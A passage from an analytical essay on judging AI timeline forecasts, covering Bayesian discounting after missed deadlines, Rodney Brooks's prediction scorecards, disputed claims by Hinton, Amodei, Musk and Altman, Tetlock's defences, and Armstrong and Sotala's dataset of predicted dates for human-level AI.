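The number of failed predictions would be the same however good the forecasters were, because every deadline that passes before the event happens is a miss. Every past prediction that a living person would be dead by now has also failed, but that doesn't mean a 95-year-old is likely to live much longer. The misses are also an extreme case of correlated errors. If human-level AI didn't arrive by 2000, every earlier deadline failed too, so fifty misses are no more evidence than the latest one alone.

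The sceptics' record has the same defect in reverse. Someone who predicted every January since 1960 that human-level AI would not arrive that year would have been right for decades, and their record would still be perfect just before it arrived.

The misses reveal overconfidence. Suppose that forecasters in 1960, 1980 and 2000 each gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving within twenty years. These periods don't overlap, so each is a new test. If all three forecasts were well calibrated, the chance that all three would miss was 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Had the forecasters each said 20%, the chance would have been 0.8³, or 51%, and the misses would be unremarkable. The evidence therefore depends on how much probability people placed on the years that have passed, and anyone making the argument needs to show that the old forecasts were confident. Herbert Simon's "within twenty years"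 was confident enough to count, but Shane Legg's 10% chance by 2018 was not.

How far should a confident miss lower our trust in the next forecast? Suppose a forecasting method is either good, in which case the events it calls 90% likely happen 90% of the time, or poor, in which case they happen 30% of the time. At first we think the two equally probable, so we should give an event that the method calls 90% likely a chance of 60%. The method then gives human-level AI a 90% chance by 2000, and 2000 passes. A good method misses like this 10% of the time and a poor one 70%, so the probability that the method is good becomes

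(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 1/8.

The next time it says 90%, we should believe 1/8 × 0.9 + 7/8 × 0.3, or about 38%.

That is a heavy discount, though it leaves the probability well above zero, and it applies in full only if the new forecast comes from the same method. If we think there is an even chance that a new method shares the old one's quality, and know nothing else about it, the probability is halfway between 38% and 60%, or 49%. Most of the disagreement is about how likely the new method is to share the old one's quality. A critic who sees the same wishful thinking in 1965 and 2025 will apply nearly the whole discount. Someone who thinks that extrapolating measured trends has little in common with Simon's reasoning will apply very little of it, and has to defend the newer method on its own results.

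A miss also changes a modest forecast less than people tend to assume. Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. Once 2018 had passed without it, the 50% became (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 44%.

The argument from past failures depends on AGI not having arrived yet. Anyone who accepts the September 2026 claims that it has arrived must count a forecast of AGI "by the end of 2026" as correct, which ends the unbroken run of failures.

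### From geopolitics to technology

Superforecasters earned their name mostly on geopolitical questions, such as whether a government would fall or a treaty be signed within the year. Aldous quotes a study of the original tournaments in which the top performers, chosen each year and put into teams, stayed accurate for two more years "across hundreds of questions and a wide array of topics". He adds that his own simulations give reason to re-examine how well a single tournament identifies talent, but two further years of good results are hard to attribute to luck alone.

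In the 2022 tournament, forecasters with this general skill matched specialists in their own fields, which is good evidence that the skill carries over to technology on average, but it carried over worst to AI. People who forecast world affairs learn that dramatic events seldom happen by the deadline, and expecting the same of hydrogen and carbon capture also worked well. On AI benchmarks, where change was fast and accelerating, this expectation led the superforecasters to give the actual outcomes less than half the probability that the experts gave them.

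A similar question arises when the forecaster is a machine. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* notes that many of the same people doubted this would mean much. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. One respondent added that, with several systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat the score by chance. The point about data applies to any forecaster whose record comes from questions on which plenty of data is available.

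### From short horizons to long ones

There is least evidence on whether skill at forecasting a few years ahead carries over to forecasting several decades ahead, the step that matters most in debates about AI. People get better at forecasting when they find out quickly that they were wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes long-range forecasting as a field with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", meaning that nobody is sure which near-term events would indicate that a distant one is coming.

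Participants in the tournament discussed the long-run risks for four months and were rewarded for persuasive arguments, but neither side changed its view much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. If that is right, a forecaster may be disciplined about next year and much less so about 2100, so a good record on one-year forecasts would not make the forecast for 2100 reliable.

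The superforecasters predicted the price of computing and the growth in spending on it, both of which are inputs to Bio Anchors, the model of AI timelines that Dan Luu criticised. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the model gives about a 35% chance that AI will have transformed the world by 2070 when it uses their predictions. Asked directly, the median superforecaster said 3.75%. They may well have had good reasons to reject the model, but in that case the accuracy of their forecasts of computing prices, however many there are, is little evidence of whether the 3.75% was sensible.

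*The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* criticises the tournament's organisers for wanting to make the forecasts more relevant to policymakers before they had conclusive evidence of accuracy. Forecasts about 2100 couldn't meet that standard until it was too late to act on them. A policymaker could more reasonably use them as a rough guide to what informed people think, and prefer plans that don't fail badly if either side is wrong.

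### From benchmarks to society

A forecaster who is right about benchmarks may still be wrong about AI's effects. The three science fiction writers and Daniel Kokotajlo all did better on technology than on its social effects. The AI 2025 respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue but overestimated public concern, so we can't correct such errors by assuming that people who know AI always overstate or always understate its effects.

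The next large group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave 1% and the experts 9%. Others cover labour force participation in OECD countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about MATH and MMLU, but these economic questions require them to predict what employers and customers will do.

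## How do forecasters account for a missed date?

To judge whether forecasters have learned from their misses, we need to know what they said afterwards, because a score doesn't show this. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has left one of the fullest accounts. On 1 January 2018 he published three tables of dated predictions, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050, and has kept that promise so far.

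### Brooks's dates and colours

Brooks dated his predictions in three ways. NET ("no earlier than") means the event will not happen before the given year, BY means it will have happened by that year, and NIML ("not in my lifetime") means it will not happen before 2050. A few predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together make a window. The tables contain 36 NET dates, 10 BY dates and 6 NIMLs.

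He marks the results in colour, using a key he set out in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020). Green means he was right, red means he was too pessimistic because the event came sooner than he had said, and blue means he was too optimistic. A paler blue marks a NET prediction that was right but now looks too hopeful, because years later the event still hasn't happened. He first used it in 2022, for special freeway lanes for driverless cars. He had expected these no earlier than 2021, and nobody was building them.

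Brooks (2025) added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that resemble ones he predicted would take longer, but differ from what companies had promised. One example is the "flying car", which now usually means a small electric helicopter that can't drive on a road. Another is Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, whose cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel but get advice from remote staff when they're stuck.

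In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this" and that it came eight years early. But he doesn't think it is what people had been promised, because it uses remote staff. He adds that Waymo decides where to stop and rarely drops him right at his house.

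The remote staff matter in practice. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars asked people to confirm what to do at dark traffic signals. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. By January 2019, well before the San Francisco service existed, Brooks had also written that a taxi counts as driverless only if no human operates it remotely. But giving a car occasional advice is not quite operating it. His 2018 note on the prediction also said that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already do this, which suggests that the passenger's experience is the test. On that test he was much too pessimistic. It seems fairest to record both that the service arrived about eight years before his date and that the technology he had in mind has not arrived.

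Under a strict definition, a milestone counts as met later, so a "no earlier than" (NET) prediction is more likely to be scored correct and a "by this date" (BY) prediction less likely. The strict graders who lowered Ray Kurzweil's score would therefore tend to raise Brooks's.

### Are "no earlier than" predictions easier?

"No earlier than 2028" is the denial of "by the end of 2027", so neither form is inherently easier to get right. A "no earlier than" prediction is easier when the event is unlikely to happen by the date, as was true of most promises about self-driving cars. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, so anyone who had denied all eighteen would have been right each time.

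Forecasters who choose their own "no earlier than" (NET) dates can also lower their risk of being wrong by choosing early ones. A NET date sets no deadline, so Brooks's predictions about flying cars will be right even if nobody ever sells one.

Brooks himself raised this problem in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022), where he asked whether he deserved credit for saying that freeway lanes for driverless cars and self-parking garages were some years off, when nobody was working on either. Not all his BY dates were risky. In the list he published on 1 January 2018, he predicted that academics would be grumbling about the limits of deep learning by 2017, and noted that this was already happening.

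His five windows are a harder test, because each fails if the event comes too early or too late. He expected people to reach orbit on a US rocket between 2019 and 2021, and SpaceX took them there in 2020. He expected a second company to do it by 2022, but Boeing took until 2024. He expected suborbital tourist flights to run more than once a week at some point between 2022 and 2026, and now counts this as a miss. He counts the "next big thing" in AI, due between 2023 and 2027, as a hit, though this is debatable. The other two windows are still open, and he thinks one of them, which predicts a ban on human drivers in part of a major city by 2031, is in grave danger of failing. The windows make his record look more ordinary than his NET predictions alone would suggest.

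The NET predictions were still worth making, because many people in 2018 believed the opposite. Brooks wrote them to curb what he saw as irrational expectations, and a NET date does this by directly contradicting somebody's promise. He recalls that people took offence when he said electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. In 2025, electric cars made up less than 8.5% of US sales.

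The form also suits his method. He asks whether a technology is only an idea, exists as a laboratory demonstration or prototype, or is already in large-scale use, and then allows for slow adoption. His example is IPv6, an internet addressing system that engineers defined in 1996. His own rules of thumb would have predicted universal use by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 IPv6 carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the type. A forecaster who reasons this way can estimate the minimum time the remaining work will take, but delays have no obvious maximum, so a NET date is easier to defend than a BY date.

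The method may be too slow for some kinds of AI. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks writes that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely. When a reader suggested that such cycles were getting shorter, he called this the "this time is different" mistake. Chatbots look like a strong counterexample. Daniel Kokotajlo says that billions of people already talk to them, within four years of ChatGPT's release. But Brooks is thinking partly of businesses that have to reorganise their work around new software, which may well take longer.

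### Seven early verdicts

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026), Brooks graded seven predictions before their dates. He marked six NET ("no earlier than") predictions as right and one BY prediction, about suborbital flights, as missed. Four of the seven are due at the end of 2026. The other three, due a year later, are about robots that help elderly people with several physical tasks, robots that carry a parcel from the van to inside the front door, and driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities.

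Brooks made his taxi prediction easier to refute by relaxing his definition to allow remote operators, though not a safety driver in the car. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong, which he concluded would not happen.

His starting figure was already out of date. Waymo had reached ten markets by February (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major US markets*, 2026). It was in 14 cities by early September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By October it was in 15 metropolitan areas and preparing for about a dozen more (Herger, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, 2026). From 15, Waymo needs to grow a little more than threefold.

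Metropolitan areas may also be the wrong unit, because one area can include several of the 100 biggest cities. Brooks has pointed out that Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where Waymo began, is the 84th largest city in the country. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) describes a reported plan to increase its fleet fivefold, but many of those cars could go to places that Waymo already serves. Brooks will probably be right, though by a smaller margin than his arithmetic implies.

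He should still have waited. When he marked NET predictions green before their dates, he counted new forecasts as outcomes, as Kurzweil did in 2010. An early verdict on electric cars is very unlikely to be wrong, but scoring such safe predictions early also gains very little.

### What Brooks concedes about language models

In 2018 Brooks predicted that something "beyond deep learning" would become AI's next big thing between 2023 and 2027, and that it would come from work already published. Large language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the key paper on the transformer, the design behind them, had appeared in 2017. In January 2026 Brooks asked himself whether he had seen them coming and answered "No and yes". He concedes that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date.

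He arguably should have conceded more. In 2022 he complained that all the candidates, including transformers, seemed to be derivatives of deep learning. He wrote that if nothing else came along, he would "probably have to" give himself "a bad grade". Nothing else came along, and his 2026 scorecard describes language models as built on deep networks. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (2021), he had also dismissed GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, as stupid and overhyped.

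Brooks graded another of his predictions more harshly than he needed to. In 2018 he predicted that in 2025 companies would deploy a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns. In January 2026 he called this too optimistic because language models lack a lasting memory of events. But ChatGPT had been able to draw on a user's past conversations since April 2025, so a lenient grader could have marked the prediction right. Brooks now also wants the agent to talk as if it understood human emotions and expectations, which the 2018 wording doesn't mention.

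So he doesn't simply grade in his own favour. But for both the taxis and the conversational agent, he chose the interpretation that implies slower AI progress, which fits his long-standing argument that progress is slow. He does acknowledge real progress in coding assistants during 2025, in what he calls a narrow field.

### Four contested claims

Brooks explains his verdicts at length, but most famous predictions about AI get a one-word grade. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that uses AI models to check its verdicts, marks all four claims below as "Missed". Each claim is false on at least one reading and true, or close to true, on another.

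| Claim | Deadline | A reading that makes it false | A reading that helps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Better at the whole job | Better at reading one kind of scan |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: in three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | All new code | Code at Anthropic and some other companies |
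| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | About the end of 2025 | Better than the best person at every mental task | Knows more than any one person |
| Sam Altman, January 2025: "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" in 2025 | End of 2025 | Agents work alongside staff in most companies | Some companies give agents real work |

Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, also said that "people should stop training radiologists now". AI Forecast Ledger grades him on radiologists' employment, reporting that the number of US radiologists rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024, and that there is still a shortage. This is good evidence against his advice, because doctors who began to specialise in 2016 would have qualified in about 2021, when hospitals still needed them. But it doesn't test his forecast, which was about AI's performance.

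Whether Hinton's forecast about performance came true depends on the task. In a 2020 study by McKinney and colleagues, a Google system read mammograms better than all six radiologists it was compared with. No system could do a radiologist's whole job by 2021, and Brooks judged in January 2025 that none could yet. Hinton also said that it might take ten years, a remark that both Brooks and AI Forecast Ledger leave out. Those ten years end in late 2026, so if the forecast was about the whole job, only the five-year version has clearly failed.

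Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made his claim at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In October 2025 he said that it had come true within Anthropic and at a number of companies it works with. Even if it had, AI's share of all new code could be much lower. For example, if such companies write 5% of the world's new code, and AI writes 90% of theirs but only 30% of everyone else's, AI's overall share is 33%. Amodei had spoken of "the code" without qualification, to an audience with no reason to think only of Anthropic, so the natural reading is that he meant code in general, and on that reading he was wrong.

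The verdict also depends on the unit of measurement. Taylor calls Amodei's claim "false in the relevant sense" and says that the number of lines, for example, is not a relevant metric. An AI system could write 90% of the lines while people still made most of the difficult decisions. But Amodei's words fit a count of lines at least as well as any measure of difficulty, so he could fairly object to being marked wrong on that ground alone. The question of whose code he meant is a bigger problem for his prediction.

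Marcus, in *Review of past predictions*, quotes Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025. During 2025, Musk moved the date by a year and became more confident, saying that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and would arrive in 2026 "for sure". If "smarter" just means knowing more than any one person, language models arguably met the original test before he made the guess. On the strictest reading he was wrong, because Ajeya Cotra found in August 2026, eight months after the deadline, that AI still could not match a top player at the game Slay the Spire 2. Taylor judges a similar claim by Musk "mostly false" and notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate.

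Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the most cautious claim of the four. The heading on AI Forecast Ledger, "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", leaves out his words "may" and "first". With those words, the claim is hard to refute, because some companies were already giving programming work to agents in 2025. Dan Luu would not have graded it, because he excludes predictions that say only "may". But Altman also wrote that agents might "materially change the output of companies". That part probably failed for companies in general, though not necessarily for every software company, because people used AI for only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, according to Benjamin Todd's figures.

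### Seven defences

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on world politics to make forecasts, then went back to them once the outcomes were known. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he describes seven defences they used after a miss. Each can be correct, so he doesn't treat them as mere excuses. For each defence, the table gives a test that a grader of AI predictions could apply.

| Defence | When it is legitimate |
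|---|---|
| The conditions for my forecast weren't met | The forecaster stated the conditions beforehand |
| An outside shock intervened | The shock was too unusual for a reasonable forecast to allow for |
| I was almost right | A measurement shows how close it was |
| Only the timing was off | The event has since happened, and the delay was short compared with the predicted wait |
| Such things are unpredictable | The forecaster expressed little confidence before the miss and is no more confident now |
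| I made the right mistake | The forecaster said beforehand which error would do more harm |
| Something improbable happened | The forecaster gave a probability and is well calibrated on other questions |

Brooks almost entirely rejects outside shocks as an excuse for missed dates. In January 2021 he refused to let people blame Covid, because forecasters who are too optimistic have by definition allowed too little for the unexpected. He later applied the same rule to himself. His suborbital prediction failed after Blue Origin paused its tourist flights to concentrate on reaching the Moon, and he explains this but still concludes that he was too optimistic. His rule is a good one for anyone who gives a firm date, though it would be harsh on a forecaster who had explicitly excluded wars and pandemics.

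Forecasters who say a missed prediction was almost right should also admit when a correct one was almost wrong. Brooks predicted that a private company would launch people on a suborbital flight by the end of 2018. Virgin Galactic did so on 13 December, and a three-week delay would have made his prediction wrong.

"Only the timing was off" is the most tempting defence of a missed AI prediction and often the weakest, because the date may be the only thing in dispute. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a reasonable account of what he now believes, but his forecast was striking because of its five-year deadline, since few people doubted that software would get better at reading scans.

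Forecasters' claim that only their timing was wrong also becomes less convincing each time they repeat it. In January 2025, Brooks counted eleven consecutive years in which Musk had predicted fully self-driving Teslas "next year". The first prediction allowed about a year, but about ten had already passed. A grader can reasonably allow some lateness, but not restart the allowance each year when the prediction is repeated.

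Forecasters also commonly defend AI predictions by saying that the words meant something narrower, a defence that Tetlock's list doesn't quite cover. Hinton says he meant only images, Amodei can point to Anthropic's own code, and Brooks says that a taxi with remote helpers isn't driverless. The best evidence for a narrower reading is something the forecaster wrote before the outcome was known, and Brooks has some from 2019. Without such evidence, a grader should ask how the original audience would have understood the words.

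Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed used these defences more than those whose forecasts had come true. He also tested whether experts changed their minds enough. Before the outcome was known, he asked them how likely it would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was. Those answers, combined with their initial confidence in each view, determine how much they should update. The calculation is the same one that lowered trust in a forecasting method from 60% to 38% after a confident prediction failed. Experts who turned out to be wrong generally updated less than their own answers required. This is good evidence of a bias in political experts, and there is no obvious reason why AI forecasters should be free of it.

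### *When Prophecy Fails*

People who think AI forecasters never learn sometimes compare them to a doomsday cult, usually drawing on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. Observers secretly joined the group. According to the book, when no flood came, the most committed members believed more firmly than before and began to seek converts. The case became a standard illustration of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

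Thomas Kelly disputes this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which draws on newly unsealed papers from the study. He finds that the group was seeking converts well before the date, and that it soon stopped and broke apart afterwards. He also finds that the researchers interfered with the group. Riecken, for example, posed as a spiritual authority within it. Martin did go on to lead another spiritual movement, but on Kelly's evidence the book's central claim about her followers is false.

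Even if the book were accurate, it would tell us very little about AI forecasters. It describes one small group, which included undercover researchers, and a prophecy that no measurement could have supported. Musk's repeated deadlines may be a similar case, but we can't tell from his public statements whether missing one made him more certain or whether he just kept making the same promise, perhaps for commercial reasons.

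Other AI forecasters have changed their minds. Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo worked out later dates when progress fell behind the schedule in *AI 2027*, and the LEAP panel raised its expectations for AI after underestimating it in 2025. Tetlock's work suggests asking whether they changed their forecasts enough. We could check that only if they had said beforehand how much a miss should change their minds.

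## What does a prediction reveal about the time it was made in?

Besides grading a prediction against what happened, a reader can treat it as evidence about the people who made it and the time they lived in. That evidence doesn't depend on the outcome, so even a prediction that failed completely may be worth studying. For instance, Herbert Simon's failed prediction about "any work a man can do" is good evidence that people in the 1960s feared automation, because he was trying to calm that fear.

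### Grunwald's argument

The German philosopher Armin Grunwald has made a systematic case for this reading. Nobody can observe the future or deduce it by logic, so we can examine only the pictures of it that people have today. In *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures*, Grunwald calls these pictures "present futures" and distinguishes them from "future presents", the states of the world that will come about. He takes both terms from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. He finds a similar idea in Augustine, who wrote in 397 that people who claim to see future events may be seeing their causes and signs, which already exist.

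According to Grunwald, people make these pictures from established knowledge, estimates based on that knowledge, the assumption that other things will stay as they are, unsupported suppositions, values, and pure speculation. Ray Kurzweil's argument for his 2029 Turing Test bet mixes several of these. The past performance of computer chips was established knowledge in 2002, and he used it to estimate when chips would match the brain. He had much less support for his belief that engineers would copy the brain region by region.

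People with different knowledge and values will imagine different futures, so disagreement about the future reflects disagreement in the present. If forecasts roughly agree, a planner can rely on them. If they differ moderately, a planner can treat them as a set of scenarios and look for a policy that would work in most of them. If they differ too much even for that, Grunwald concludes in a 2015 article, they reveal "exclusively something about us in the present". *Present futures from Grunwald*, part of a master's thesis, translates the passage.

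### How to interpret a prediction

Grunwald developed the argument for use in technology assessment, a field of research that advises politicians and the public about new technologies. Its practitioners have traditionally tried to work out a technology's consequences and judge whether they are acceptable. In *Hermeneutic technology assessment*, Mehnert and Grunwald (2024) propose to correct and extend this approach by studying the pictures of the future themselves. An analyst using this hermeneutic, or interpretive, method asks who made a picture, what they wanted to achieve with it, which parts rest on knowledge, and why people discuss the technology in these terms rather than others.

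Mehnert (2024), in *The Futures Circle*, divides the analysis into steps taken from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's account of how stories work. Simon and Newell's chess prediction can illustrate them. The analyst begins with "prefiguration", the shared hopes, fears and assumptions that a prediction's authors drew on. Simon and Newell could count on an audience that regarded chess as a mark of intelligence. The next step is "configuration", how the authors shaped this material, including the medium, the wording and what they left out. Simon and Newell chose a lecture to operations researchers, a short list and a ten-year deadline. "Refiguration" is how the prediction changes the thinking of people who take it up. Later writers made the chess prediction a stock example of overconfidence, often omitting its condition about the rules. By then it was part of the culture from which people make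 new predictions, so the analysis returns to prefiguration, which is why Mehnert calls the method a circle.

The demands of storytelling can mislead a reader about the mood of a period. Mehnert reads the grim high-tech worlds of 1980s cyberpunk as expressing a sense of powerlessness as technology advanced ever faster. But he also notes that stories need conflict, which is one reason technology so often turns out badly in science fiction. An analyst should ask how many of these stories would have been dark in any decade before treating them as evidence about the 1980s.

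A prediction that fits several interpretations is harder to deal with. Mehnert cites Richard Barbrook's argument that, from the 1950s on, the hope of building a conscious machine helped to justify research on computers for weapons. The predictions alone can't show whether this is true, because a scientist who sincerely expected conscious machines would have written much the same things as one who mainly wanted military money. To tell them apart, we would need other evidence, such as private letters or funding records. Mehnert offers his circle as a guide to the questions rather than a strict set of rules, and it includes no step for checking whether a prediction came true.

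Some authors say whether they mean to predict the future or describe the present. Ursula K. Le Guin wrote in her 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness* that "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." The people in the novel are androgynous, and she explains that she was observing that humans already are in some ways, not predicting that they would be in a thousand years. She leaves prediction to prophets, clairvoyants and futurologists, so her remark doesn't cover people who mean their dates seriously. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* is also a story, but he meant it as the most plausible course of events, so it is fair to grade it as a prediction.

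### Turing's forecast about a word

Alongside his forecast about the imitation game, Turing predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He evidently believed that anyone who said in 1950 that a machine could think should expect to be contradicted.

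The rest of his paper fits this. Turing puts "thinking machines" in quotation marks when he says that electronic computers had aroused interest in them. He then answers a series of objections, starting with the theological one that God has given souls to people and not to machines. He also says that concealing his beliefs would serve no useful purpose, which suggests that they were controversial.

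All this is good evidence of the reaction Turing expected, but only indirect evidence of what educated people thought. An author who argues against a common view has some reason to exaggerate how common it is. A poll from 1950 would be better evidence, because Turing's forecast was about how people talk, and a poll is a good way to find that out. Turing calls it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think, but that is a different question.

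Without such polls it is also hard to say whether the forecast came true. In 2000 people could say that a slow computer was "thinking" without being corrected, but they didn't mean it literally. Anyone who did could still expect an argument, for example from people persuaded by the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument that running a program could never make a machine conscious. Since Turing wrote of "general educated opinion", he presumably meant the literal sense, and in that sense the forecast had probably failed by 2000. He considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and predicted only that people would stop objecting, not that anyone would prove them wrong.

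Turing also defended making such forecasts. He wrote that scientists don't move only from one established fact to the next, and that conjectures do no harm if the author makes clear which statements are conjectures and which are proved. Conjectures are important, he wrote, because "they suggest useful lines of research". This defence would hold even if both his forecasts had failed. It also suggests that he expected some readers to disapprove of a scientist who guessed. He went too far in saying that no harm can result, since a bad conjecture can send researchers in the wrong direction even when it is clearly labelled.

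### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

A single author's words can be interpreted in many ways, so it helps to look at many predictions together. If dates for human-level AI mainly reflect the people who give them, they should vary with traits such as age or profession and change little as research advances. The 95 dated predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed allow a rough test of this.

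Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected the predictions for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Armstrong then reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year with a 50% probability if the forecaster gave one. This took some judgement, because similar wordings could produce very different dates. The research group AI Impacts later edited the data, and its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

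Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The cynical explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant to embarrass them during their career. However, an honest forecaster could also keep saying "twenty years". Suppose someone believes that human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't already arrived. The chance that it takes more than twenty years is then 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the median wait is twenty years whether the forecast is made in 1970 or 2010. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes the same point in general terms. The forecaster would have to hold the strange belief that decades of research had not raised the yearly chance.

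Another cynical explanation is the Maes–Garreau law, named by the magazine editor Kevin Kelly, that experts expect AI towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts also found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait (r = −0.017). If the law were true, older forecasters would predict shorter waits and the correlation would be clearly negative.

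Armstrong and Sotala's most striking result, that experts and non-experts gave nearly identical predictions, came from an error. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their published spreadsheet has no column for expertise, and that they seem to have used a column showing how each forecaster arrived at a date. Its "expert authority" label covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, among others, were therefore on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made an error.

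Grace's article includes new figures from Armstrong, with the forecasters sorted by profession.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The percentages are consistent with groups of only 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so a single prediction can change the figure for "others" by more than 12 points. The clustering also looks weaker than in 2012. In the new figures, 36% of predictions fall within a fifteen-year window, compared with a ten-year window for the same share in the original data.

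The median dates also differ by profession. AI Impacts' edited dataset, which excludes duplicates, survey summaries and some other entries, has 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median year by which AI would probably have arrived was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers.

So profession seems to matter much more than age. This fits the present-centred reading, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* argues that this selection makes experts' dates too early, apparently by decades, and that AGI researchers are the most affected. But an unusual belief that draws people to a field can still be right, and AGI researchers might have given earlier dates because they understood the subject better. In 2026 people are already disputing whether AGI has arrived, so 2033 looks like a better guess than 2051.

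### Did the dates change as research advanced?

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the whole set. The predicted waits were spread similarly in both groups, from which the two inferred that recent predictions could well contain the same errors as the old ones.

AI Impacts shows that this doesn't follow, because failed predictions should have shorter waits than the full set even when forecasters' habits stay the same. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the twelve predictions have failed: three of the ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Those six have an average wait of about 17 years, compared with 20 for all twelve. If failed predictions don't have shorter waits than the full set, recent forecasters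 must be predicting shorter waits than their predecessors did.

Comparing old and new predictions directly is safer. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. The share of predictors who expected AI within any given number of years differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. This suggests that forecasters were not responding much to what was happening in AI, but the evidence is weak because most of the predictions came within twenty years of one another.

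### Whose views do predictions show?

Grunwald says we can learn about "us" from pictures of the future, but most people never publish one. Sand (2019) argues in *On "not having a future"* that the visions that have attracted the most attention come from a small group of well-off, highly educated men in the Northern Hemisphere. He recalls a 1977 event in Los Angeles where about a thousand enthusiasts gathered to hear about space colonies while laid-off workers stood outside with signs asking for "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space". A historian who relied on published visions of the future would learn a lot about the enthusiasts but almost nothing about the workers.

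The same problem affects what we know about the early optimism of AI researchers. All six predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' data gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been (1/2)⁶, or less than 2%. But when Donald Michie surveyed 63 people in the early 1970s, their median wait was 50 years, longer than in eight of the ten surveys made since 2005. That median is rough because Michie apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years. Even so, it suggests that confident forecasters such as Simon were not typical of their field.

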